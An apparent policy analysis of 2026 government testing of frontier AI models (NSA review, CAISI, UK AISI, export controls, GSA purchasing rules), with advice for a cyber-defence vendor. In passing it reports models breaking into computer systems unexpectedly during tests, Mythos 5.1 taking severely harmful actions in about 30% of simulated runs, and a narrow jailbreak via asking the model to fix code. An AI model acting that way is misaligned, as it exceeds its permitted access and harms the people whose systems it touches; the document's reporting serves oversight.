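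Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* advises developers to consider whether their contracts need updating to allow for government access. It also advises companies that build on other developers' models to check how the review could affect their own timetables. A cautious developer would promise customers a release quarter instead of an exact date.

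### What a secret threshold prevents

The company can't know at day 80 whether its model will be covered. Suppose the model completes a simulated attack on an office network in three of ten attempts. If the NSA used this exercise, the model would probably be covered with a threshold of 20%, but probably not with one of 50%.

Ten attempts give a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the company couldn't be sure which side of either threshold its model was on. It could fix that by running more attempts, but it still wouldn't know the threshold or whether the NSA uses anything like this exercise.

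The company also can't tailor its safeguards to the benchmark. Better filters might change the result if the NSA tests the finished product, but they won't if it tests models with their filters off. The computing budget and agent software also affect the result, as they did in the institutes' tests, and the company can't copy settings it hasn't seen.

The company may never learn its score, because the order tells officials to share assessments only "as appropriate". The order also provides no appeal. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes him and also reports that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. In practice, the NSA would presumably need the developer's help to assess a model before release, but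 afterward it could test the model like any other customer.

Forlini lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6, and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber as models that the government has already seen. Google's model is the most relevant to a smaller company, because its name suggests that it specialises in cyber work. A company with a strong cyber model can't safely assume that modest scores in other subjects will keep it out of the review, although Google's decision to share its model doesn't prove that the NSA designated it.

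The safest assumption is that the model will be covered. If the company assumes otherwise and announces a launch for day 44, it may have to postpone by more than six weeks. If it allows for the review and then learns the model isn't covered, it can launch early or spend the time on its own red-teaming.

### Is the review a licence?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. It bases this mainly on two episodes in June and July.

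On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls required Anthropic to cut off foreign access, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, but in practice they took both models off the public market. Officials worked with Anthropic on the models' security before the models returned.

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned to give everyone access that day, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the limited launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI launched the model generally the next day.

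In a true licensing system, releasing a model without permission would be illegal. Neither episode quite amounts to that. The export controls came before the framework existed, so they can't have punished a refusal to join it, and the Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI agreed to a request. A clearer test would be a company that refused the review, released a covered model anyway and suffered for it, but no such case has been reported.

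The Center's claim about the pressure is better supported. OpenAI received its request just after the government had pulled the best models of its competitor Anthropic from the market. Section 3(c) did not protect Anthropic, because the government used a different power. A company can still refuse a request, but it has to assume that officials have other ways to stop a launch.

The administration defends the review as voluntary and short. Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because it would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases". That could work for a developer that already tests its finished model privately for a month. But GPT-5.6's general launch came 13 days late at the government's request. Officials had not yet finished the framework then, so later reviews may go more smoothly, but outsiders can't check while the rules and results stay secret.

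These events give mixed support to the pre-compliance claim. If the framework mirrors existing tests, companies that had worked with CAISI will already have the staff, model versions and records the framework requires. But although early cooperation prepared Anthropic for the tests, it didn't protect the company from the government's decision. Anthropic had been working with CAISI and its predecessor since 2024, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the controls took it offline.

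### Who controls the findings?

Others worry less about licensing than about politicians influencing or burying test results. Officials have intervened in both CAISI's leadership and its publications. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, a decision that Transformer links partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the executive order.

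CAISI also had little influence on the decisions that summer. According to Transformer, the centre played only a minor part in the export controls and in the delay and approval of GPT-5.6. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to influence the decision on Anthropic, and the centre's evaluations seem to have had little effect on it.

None of this shows that anyone changed a test result. The publication ban wasn't complete either, since CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 appeared in July, but both models are Chinese. If the centre publishes weaknesses in foreign models but not in American ones, readers will get a distorted picture even if every published number is correct.

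Secrecy can also be justified. A detailed report on how a model attacks computers could help criminals, and security agencies may know about threats they can't discuss. But the institutes withheld sensitive findings from their 2024 reports on Claude and o1 and still published scores, methods and limitations. Officials could do the same for models they review now, at least after release.

A company can reduce its dependence on their decision by reserving the right to publish basic facts about the test itself. It should also ask for the findings in writing and keep its own transcripts, so it can check a surprising result before an official acts on it.

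### The centre in late 2026

Executive Order 14434 is the terminology order that renamed CAISI as CAISSI, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Companies may have to adopt the new term too. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Trump expects the Securities and Exchange Commission to make it compulsory, although a binding rule could face legal challenges.

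Chris Fall, who replaced Burns as the centre's director, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

By November, with Raman still filling in, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Critics fear that the White House could use the arrangement to alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Defenders of the arrangement hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. The centre could use the money, as it has only $10 million a year. Transformer reported in July that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the centre.

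Congress began asking in August why the public reports had stopped. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. CAISI still works on testing methods, and NIST published its draft guidance on uplift studies in November. A company can therefore learn how the centre thinks tests should work, but not how recent American models performed.

An agreement that depends on one official's assurances may not last after that official leaves. Companies should therefore put the important terms in the contract, including who in the White House may see the results, and have technical contacts in government as well as senior ones.

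### Outside auditors and the White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

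In October, Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has a 120-day deadline and has told AI companies to report incidents. Clayton may also let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

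The accord had no published timetable until members of the task force met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls |
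| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; aim for an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls have to monitor whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Such monitoring could have helped in July, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did this during tests. An auditor could check the network settings, read a sample of transcripts and confirm that the monitors work.

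Auditors hired by a company can't fully replace government testers. The Associated Press points out that large AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see and stop using them. Auditors also may not have access to the NSA's benchmark or classified information about attackers. But they can visit often and examine a company's management, which a short pre-release test leaves out. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role is left for government testing if companies set up their own systems and hire evaluators. One sensible answer is for auditors to check a company's routine work while the centre tests the most dangerous capabilities and sometimes repeats an auditor's tests.

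Smaller companies haven't signed the accord and have no duty to follow it. But if the signatories set up a standards body, their customers may come to expect other companies to meet the same standards. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become a standard of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

Banks could apply some of that pressure sooner. On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners how to assess banks' use of AI. According to Jones Day, the framework includes limits on what an agent may do, ways to shut it off and defences against hidden instructions in the material it reads. It creates no new requirements, but examiners may refer to it during inspections. A bank that buys the company's cyber-defence agent could reasonably ask for test results on all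 three, and the company could supply them much more easily if it already kept its logs in a form an institute could check.

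## Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British institute: testing across borders

A company can satisfy American reviewers and still be unable to let another government test the same model. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and UK AISI didn't get to test it before the release. By mid-October the institute was testing other new models, but the government didn't say whether Mythos 5.1 was one of them.

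### From the September release to the October statement

On 1 September, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Amazon's cloud business offered Claude Fable 5.1 to all its customers (AWS, 2026). Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which keeps the model's full cyber and biology abilities. A customer in the United Arab Emirates, for example, could buy Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, according to tbreak. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

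About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. According to The Indian Express, the letter said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model. De Zoete also pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him crediting the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers.

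Anthropic gave no reason for its decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5, even though it had also restricted that model to selected American organisations. Anthropic's pause on some outside cyber tests after the July incidents may explain the change, but not why American testers got Mythos 5.1.

Pressure from the White House is a more likely explanation. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". According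 to Politico, Anthropic appeared to be following the request, but neither the company nor the White House has confirmed that this was why Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with UK AISI.

The request was for a delay rather than a permanent ban. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Once a model is on sale, British testers can use it like any other customer. But they will have missed the period when the developer could most easily change the safeguards, and they won't have a helpful-only version.

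UK AISI could open an account and test Fable 5.1, but only with its safeguards on. British testers had seen Mythos 5 attack a real software project in July. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but the British testers couldn't check this improvement without access to the new model.

On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others. When reporters asked about access, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" while it relied on other countries' technology. But he said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the newest models.

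The government has since given the institute more money and a bigger international role. It announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries, 10 Downing Street reported. Neither announcement mentioned Mythos 5.1.

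### The June cut-off

Export controls had already cut off Anthropic's foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 once that year. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five Democratic US senators, describes the sequence. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

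Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Giving access to a foreign national in the United States can count as a "deemed export", so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users abroad.

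The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It also said other public models could do the same work. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. But Transformer had reported that CAISI played only a minor part.

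Customers and governments abroad had little time to prepare. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost that access within days. The partners that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, when Mythos 5.1 was out.

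Security specialists argued in an open letter that the controls mainly deprived Western defenders of their best tools, because Chinese open-weight models were only months behind (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). The senators added that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. Investors may have expected customers to switch, although share prices also move for other reasons.

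Supporters think the government will need these powers again. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* argues that the powers help put Americans' security first, but points out a gap in the controls. Developers use new models internally for months before announcing them, so foreign employees could be working with a stronger model that the government knows little about.

Kessler also told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route set out in the June executive order.

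### What a British test is worth elsewhere

UK AISI had already tested Fable 5's safeguards when Commerce cut off access. Anthropic says the institute, the US government, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours testing them without finding a universal jailbreak. Neither that testing nor Anthropic's work with CAISI prevented the export order.

A mutual recognition agreement would give foreign tests more weight. Under such an agreement, each country accepts certain test results or certificates from the other, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the tests. There is no sign of one for frontier AI models. Neither UK AISI nor the American centre certifies models, so there is no certificate to recognise, and UK AISI describes its agreements with other countries in terms of joint work:

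| Partner | Date | What the agreement covers, according to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| France (the research institute Inria) | February 2024 | Advancing AI safety research |
| United States | April 2024 | Joint tests, shared research and model access, exchanges of experts |
| Australia | May 2026 | Best practice in evaluation, shared research findings |
| Germany | June 2026 | Working together on safe development and on understanding and managing risks |

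Of these four descriptions, only the American one mentions access to models. Even there, the agreement didn't stop another part of the US government from asking developers to make Britain wait.

A British test is therefore useful evidence abroad, but it doesn't give a company any right to sell its model. An official in Berlin can read the report and decide how much to trust it, especially if it names the exact model version and explains the method. The company could also propose that other institutes informally recognise the results. If UK AISI has already run its 40 cyber-defence exercises, the Australian institute might repeat five to check the set-up and spend the rest of its time on questions that Britain didn't cover.

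This depends on UK AISI continuing to get models early. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American testers can't easily make up for the lost British work.

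A South Korean official told MLex in July that American influence over model releases had caused unease among the leading institutes. Still, UK AISI's early test of Astra and its work on Gemini 4 Argon suggest that McBride's prediction hasn't come true yet.

### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI because British law gives the institute no right to test a model. This counts against the pre-compliance claim, since a company that had tested with the institute for years could withhold a major release without legal penalty. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

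In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers had told MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants developers of high-risk systems to:

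- give independent evaluators meaningful access;
- provide evidence for their safety claims;
- have a system reassessed after any material change to its abilities, safeguards or use.

UK AISI would provide technical evidence, while a separate regulator could delay a release, suspend a service or pause dangerous training.

Ministers have kept testing voluntary while leaving open the possibility of a law. In July, Narayan defended the voluntary system by telling Parliament that UK AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he didn't rule out a law. The Mythos 5.1 release weakened his argument two months later. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever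 necessary", but at the end of November Burnham was still offering companies evaluations instead of requiring them.

A British law couldn't force Anthropic to hand over a model that American law forbids it to export. If the two governments gave conflicting orders, a company might stop selling in Britain. A duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would also have missed Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic didn't offer it there. Parliament could close this gap by requiring access to the underlying model of any product on sale, which would have covered Fable 5.1, but the American government could still block the transfer.

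The duty would be more effective against a company that refused a test because it feared a bad result or wanted to launch sooner. No foreign government would be blocking the test, so the company would have to either accept it or lose its British customers.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what to test. eWeek points out that a law could cover either the base model alone or the whole agent, with its tools, passwords and network access. For a company selling a cyber-defence agent, testing the whole agent is much more relevant, because the agent can change a customer's server. But agents change often, and if every new tool required another assessment, UK AISI's hundred or so technical experts couldn't keep up. Parliament could let accredited private testers handle the routine cases.

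Burnham is also seeking an international agreement, which he calls the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four aims is to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The Commons committee wants Britain to make cooperation on model access one of its G20 goals, but says the talks must not delay protections at home. That caution seems wise, given that Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

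### What to settle before selling in several countries

If the company with the cyber-defence exercises is American and also wants customers in Britain and Germany, it should settle four questions before it sets a launch date.

The company's release calendar gives American officials access to the model from 44 to 14 days before launch. If they insist on finishing before UK AISI starts, UK AISI gets at most two weeks, which is too little for full expert red-teaming. Giving UK AISI 20 business days, or four weeks, would delay the launch by two weeks even if its testers found nothing to fix.

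The company should therefore ask American officials in writing, at the start of negotiations, whether both governments can test at the same time. Meanwhile, UK AISI can prepare its tests on the company's previous model.

The June export order depended on nationality, so it would have covered a German engineer working for a customer in Ohio. The company needs to know which employees, contractors and customers can access its model, including through other software. It should get legal advice before asking people about their nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also recommends keeping records of when a company suspended access and which model it used instead.

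Customers abroad need a fallback, such as the company's previous model. The company should run its 40 exercises on that model too and give customers both sets of results. Otherwise, a British hospital could suddenly depend on a model that nobody had tested for its needs.

Keeping the weights on the company's American servers makes theft harder, but it wouldn't exempt UK AISI from an order like June's, which banned foreigners from using the models at all. UK AISI would keep transcripts on its own machines, so the agreement should specify how long it may hold them and whether it may finish its report if it loses access during testing.

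Customers will also ask about their own data. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that this had a downside with customers. The company should tell customers how long it keeps their logs and in which country.

*What may one government tell another?* A reasonable opening proposal would be:

| Material | Institute running the test | Other governments |
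|---|---|---|
| Model version, test dates and hours | Yes | Yes |
| Scores and methods | Yes | Yes, in confidence until launch |
| Full transcripts | Yes | Only if the company agrees |
| Working jailbreaks | Yes | After the company has had time to fix them, except in an emergency |
| Weights | No | No |

The June dispute is a good reason to share jailbreaks carefully. Anthropic believes a report of one narrow technique led to the order against both its models. If UK AISI passes a jailbreak to American officials, it should state how serious the weakness is and whether models already on sale can do the same thing. The company should receive the report at the same time, so it can respond before anyone acts on it. But it shouldn't be able to veto an urgent warning. If British testers find that a model can shut down hospital networks, other governments need to know that day.

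## Federal purchasing: GSA, CAISI and the USAi platform

A government can also influence how companies test their models by deciding what to buy. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts and runs shared services for other federal agencies. If it bought only models with good results on CAISI's tests, vendors would have a commercial reason to adopt those tests, even without a new law. GSA and CAISI signed an agreement in March 2026 that could be a step toward such a policy. So far, though, federal purchasing rules mostly require vendors to provide documents and notices.

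### What CAISI supplies and what agencies see

USAi is a platform where federal agencies can try AI models before they buy one. GSA launched it as a free service in August 2025. By the following spring, it had 15 pilot agencies and a long waiting list, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026). In September 2026, GSA began charging each agency a platform fee plus the cost of its use, FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports.

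Under the March agreement, CAISI supplies methods and tools. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality in federal employees' work on USAi. GSA says CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests. The two agencies promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use for their own missions, and tools for measuring a model's performance after an agency starts using it.

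This is quite different from CAISI's national security testing. An agency that processes benefit claims needs to know whether a model summarises a claim correctly, and cyber range tests don't measure that.

USAi gives agencies a dashboard showing how a model performs in particular uses and how likely it is to disclose information it shouldn't, according to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. Agencies can rerun the evaluations to check for drift, a decline in a model's performance over time. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said GSA had not recommended how often to do this because that depends on what the agency uses the model for.

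Vendors know much less about how GSA produces the figures. GSA did not answer questions about its current evaluation methods, scoring or whether it would publish results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A vendor therefore can't prepare for the dashboard as it can for a public benchmark, though it can ask an agency that has tried its model to share the results.

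There is also little public evidence of what the agreement has produced. In October, Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said his agency handles the "boring" acquisition and testing work so that others can start using AI quickly. FedScoop's account of his talk mentions neither CAISI nor the promised checklists. CAISI may have helped GSA behind the scenes, but it was a small office that had lost two directors since April and probably had little time to spare.

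### What the purchasing rules ask for

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, set the general policy. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI and encourages them to favour American systems, avoid dependence on a single vendor and include testing and monitoring terms in their contracts. It leaves the choice of tests to each agency.

M-26-04, from December 2025, applies only to large language models. It carries out President Trump's order that agencies buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning the models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies have to ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more, including bias test results.

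GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026 went further. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a vendor to provide, on request:

- an explanation of how the system makes decisions;
- system cards or similar documents consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing risks from AI;
- its methods for testing compliance with the unbiased AI principles;
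- known biases, limitations and performance figures;
- anything else an agency needed for its own assessment of the system's impact.

The government could also have run its own automated benchmarks on the live product at any time. The vendor would have had to provide the interface for these tests, but the government could have kept the questions and methods secret. The draft doesn't mention CAISI or any other institute.

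Contractors objected to much of this, especially a ban on AI components from foreign companies. GSA published a revised clause in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the revised clause still imposed duties on developers and service providers who had not signed the main contract. The revised clause also let vendors withhold trade secrets from the documents they provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

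On 28 September, GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", which lets it use new contract terms before completing a formal rule. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own paperwork is generally exempt.

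| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Evidence the vendor provides | Institute test required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Still federal policy | No standard set, because agencies write their own terms | No |
| M-26-04 | The order behind it still applies | Use policy, model or system card, user guidance, feedback channel; bias-test results if an agency asks | No |
| GSA's March draft | Replaced | Documents on request and an interface for the government's benchmarks | No |
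| GSA's September clause | In force since 19 October, with a formal rule to follow | Documents on request, a record of the system's steps, notice of changes and incidents | None reported |

The final clause has a looser rule on bias. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles on request, even though GSA removed the list of principles from the clause.

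The government also kept its right to test models automatically for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but said she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Vendors also can't write a test for something the government hasn't defined. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves officials less room to misuse it politically. He also welcomed the power to suspend a model, because AI tools can behave in unexpected ways.

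Vendors must disclose whether they have changed a model at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If UK AISI reports a jailbreak to a company and suggests a fix, the company might have to disclose the resulting change. Companies should record the reason for every such change and ask a lawyer which ones to disclose. Most agencies would probably welcome the fix, but they may object if they learn about it only after signing the contract.

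### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

Vendors can also get outside evaluation results through a separate NIST programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Launched in July 2026, it tests models on data that their developers haven't seen. The programme is voluntary, and NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it (Bennet 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

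The first three tasks involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers can volunteer a model for testing, and organisations with suitable data can offer to help create a new test. NIST planned four phases. It would accept very few outside models and tests in the first, while it worked out how to run the programme with partners, and a small number in the second.

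A vendor whose model analyses images could ask NIST for one of these places. The company with the cyber-defence exercises could not enter yet, because its agent reads text and runs commands. It could offer NIST data for a cyber-defence test, but it would then know the questions in advance, so NIST would have to exclude the company's model from the comparison or write new exercises for it.

A good AITE result might impress a buyer, but there is no sign that agencies require one. The two memoranda and the March draft predate the programme, and published accounts of the September clause don't mention it.

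### Requirements, preferences and predictions

A vendor that has never dealt with CAISI can sell to the government if it provides the documents and notices its contract requires. This counts against the claim that adopting an institute's tests now will satisfy later contracts. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that companies already recording their model versions, limitations and test methods will have much less work to do when an agency asks for them.

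Buyers' stated preferences have little to do with the dangers the institutes test for. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its main list of pre-negotiated contracts in August 2025. Its purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, said at the time that the agency was looking for "truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias" (FedScoop, *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*), but he didn't mention weapons or cyber attack.

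USAi could still give an advantage to companies that adopt CAISI's methods. If GSA builds its dashboard on those methods, a vendor that already uses them will have found many of its model's weaknesses before an agency does. But GSA hasn't published its methods, so a vendor would have to guess whether they match CAISI's.

Purchasing may also influence the standards. *GSA Is Reworking How New Tech Reaches Federal Agencies* (Smith, 2026) reports that GSA now pilots new technology before passing the results to standards bodies, reversing the old order. A company in an early pilot could therefore help shape a future standard, which is different from complying with one in advance.

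Commentators expected purchasing rules to become strict sooner than they did. In May 2026, when the White House was considering an order on AI security, GovWin IQ wrote that such an order would formally require federal contractors to have models evaluated before deployment. The order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary review instead.

In April, National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warned that GSA would soon add the March clause to its existing pre-negotiated contracts and give vendors 60 days to accept it. GSA left the clause out of its notice for that update and then rewrote it twice. The article correctly predicted a binding clause, and GSA is now adding the final version to those contracts. But a company that rushed to remove every foreign component in April would have been preparing for a ban that GSA dropped in June. Keeping good records was much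 safer, because every version of the clause required them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best evidence that a testing agreement doesn't secure a company's place as a government supplier. The company signed one in 2024. In February 2026, it refused to remove restrictions that prevented the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

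The order also affected agencies with no part in the dispute. The Federal Communications Commission started a trial of Claude on 23 February and cancelled it on 11 March, Poulson reports in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put AI on its classified networks.

Civilian agencies soon began to return to Anthropic. The commission restarted its trial in July under a $1 contract. In August, a federal court in California struck down a related government action as unlawful retaliation, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Two weeks later, GSA nonetheless announced a 40% discount on Claude for federal, state and local governments (MeriTalk, *GSA Expands Claude OneGov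 Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*).

The dispute was about how the military could use Claude. It shows that good test results can't settle a disagreement over permitted uses, but not that agencies ignore those results. Good results don't seem to have brought the company back either. GovWin IQ reported in May that government leaders had noticed Anthropic's Mythos model because it could find security flaws, and that Trump thought the company could "be of great use".

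GSA's March draft would have brought the same disagreement into civilian contracts. It gave the government the right to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a task because of the vendor's own policies. A company could have spent months strengthening its refusals with an institute's help, and its government contract would then have restricted their use. GSA pulled back from the broad licence in June. A vendor should still compare its acceptable-use policy with the contract before paying for test evidence, because a conflict could end the sale however strong the evidence is.

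### Purchasing in Britain

In British government purchasing, the department that uses an AI system does more of the work of explaining it. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish records of tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. These records cover how a tool works, how well it performs and what risks it carries, so a department will usually need to get much of the information from the vendor. Guidance from February 2025 also gives buyers optional questions to ask suppliers about whether they use AI to write bids or provide services.

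None of this makes a UK AISI test a condition of sale. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal to give the institute a say in purchasing requirements would bring Britain closer to the arrangement between GSA and CAISI. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office might help, since that ministry has long overseen purchasing policy. For now, a vendor can use the same performance figures and list of limitations in both countries but will need to present them differently.

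### Answering an agency's request

Suppose a federal agency wants to buy the company's cyber-defence agent to investigate break-ins at its regional offices. Before signing, it asks for evidence that the agent works and that the company can meet GSA's clause. The company could divide the work like this:

| The agency asks for | Records the company can reuse | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the agent can do the job | Report on the 40 scored exercises | A trial on a copy of one regional office's network |
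| A system card | Model version, known limitations, summary of the safeguard tests | A version for readers who don't work in AI |
| Methods for testing truthfulness | The format of the exercises | Exercises in which the evidence is incomplete |
| A record of the agent's steps | Inspect transcripts, as a starting point for the design | A summary in the product, available on screen and to the agency's own software |
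| Access for the government's tests | The interface it built for the institute | The same interface, connected to the agency's version |
| Changes made for foreign governments | The log of fixes after UK AISI's tests | Legal advice on which changes to disclose |

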